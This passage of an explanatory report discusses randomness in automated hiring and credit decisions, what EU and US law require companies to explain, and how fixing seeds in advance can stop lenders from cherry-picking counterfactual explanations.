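The result is less relevant to companies where a screening model's recommendation leads directly to a rejection, as it did here. The officers in the experiment read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. If the company says that its managers decide for themselves, it could repeat the experiment by running the model twice on every application, showing the manager one result at random, and checking whether which result the manager sees changes who gets an interview.

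Asking for human review is still reasonable, though its effects vary. Lee and colleagues describe child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania whose judgement narrowed a racial gap in investigations from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%, and judges in Kentucky who overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable White ones.

### What companies have to explain by law

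Under the European Union's AI Act, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets a person demand a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most kinds of high-risk AI system. The decision must significantly affect the person, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

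The right to an explanation under Article 86 probably applies already, though this is not entirely clear. In 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems, and those for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 didn't change. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) reproduces the proposed wording, in which the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter. A company could still argue that the right doesn't apply yet, because the article that defines high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections.

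The same delay affects applicants who complain that nobody told them AI was used. Article 26(11) requires organisations to inform people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, but the proposal postponed this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. For now, applicants may have a right under the Act to an explanation from a company that doesn't yet have to tell them it used AI.

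The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, partly fills this gap. If a company makes a significant decision by automated means alone, it has to say so and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. In many cases, people can also contest the decision and ask for a human to step in, which may help a rejected applicant more than an explanation would.

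In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what counts as meaningful information. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An Austrian court found this insufficient. The Court of Justice ruled that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

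An expert in the Austrian case wanted the firm to disclose its scores from the six months before and after the woman's, so that she could check the explanation in what would have been a small distribution audit.

Both EU laws would probably require a rejection letter to disclose that an intermediate step was drawn at random, because leaving this out would misdescribe the procedure. That disclosure alone would probably not be enough, because the applicant still wouldn't know which data mattered. A better letter could read: "Our software compares each applicant with one past employee, chosen by a weighted random draw. Your two-year employment gap raised your chance of rejection from 20% to 40%." This is an inference from the wording of the laws, which don't mention random steps.

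US rules on refusing credit require a lender to give specific reasons. The regulation, as quoted in the forum thread *Reg B adverse action*, doesn't accept "internal standards" or a failed credit score as a reason. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Lenders who use a standard form can't tick the closest reason if it wasn't the one they used, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile.

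If a lender used a model like the screening company's, "an intermediate step was drawn at random" would almost certainly fail as a reason under the US rule, since it doesn't name anything about the borrower. "Your file most resembled borrower B's" would also fail if that wasn't why the model used B. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it could perhaps write "length of employment", which the model did consider, and never mention that someone with an identical file might have got the loan. The rule is therefore good at excluding invented reasons but may let a lender leave out the draw.

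Creel and Hellman suggest three purposes for explanations: keeping out improper reasons, showing people what to improve, and letting them correct false data. Knowing about the draw does little for any of these, but the applicant does learn that applying again with the same file might work, which they would not learn from a stated reason such as "length of employment".

### Fixing the seeds of explanations in advance

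The software a company uses to explain a decision can also rely on chance. A common kind of explanation tells people what they would have had to change to get a different result. There are usually many possible answers, and the software searches for one partly at random, so a different seed may give a different explanation.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how a lender could exploit this. Bob's model refuses Alice a loan, and his software finds two explanations. The first is that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work, and the second is that she would have got it if she had been a man. Bob says he prefers explanations that change the fewest details, which favours the second, but he sends her the first.

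The researchers tested whether an auditor could notice a restriction on which details an explanation may change. They explained a model's predictions from census data, sometimes allowing any detail to change and sometimes forbidding changes to sensitive ones such as sex and marital status. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations needed fewer changes on average, rather than more as expected, because the search stops at the first answer it finds. In another test, none of the first ten explanations gave any sign of the restriction, and only 8 of the first 100 did.

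A replay can't reveal the runs that Bob left out, so Hinns and colleagues propose that a policy should determine the seeds. For instance, it could require providers to declare a set of seeds in advance or to combine the results from several seeds.

Requiring Bob to publish the results of seeds fixed in advance would help a great deal when a problem shows up often. If 70% of seeds produce an explanation that mentions gender, he needs only about three tries on average to find one that doesn't. If he has to publish the results of ten fixed seeds, the chance that none mentions gender is about six in a million. If only 10% of seeds produce an explanation that mentions it, a set of ten will include no such explanation 35% of the time, so the set has to be larger.

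As with the screening company's draw, the seeds have to be fixed before Bob sees Alice's file. He also has to declare in advance how he will rank the explanations. In one of the researchers' examples, a lender who wants to avoid mentioning gender looks at five explanations, then switches from ranking them by the number of changed details to ranking them by the overall size of the change, which puts an explanation without gender first.
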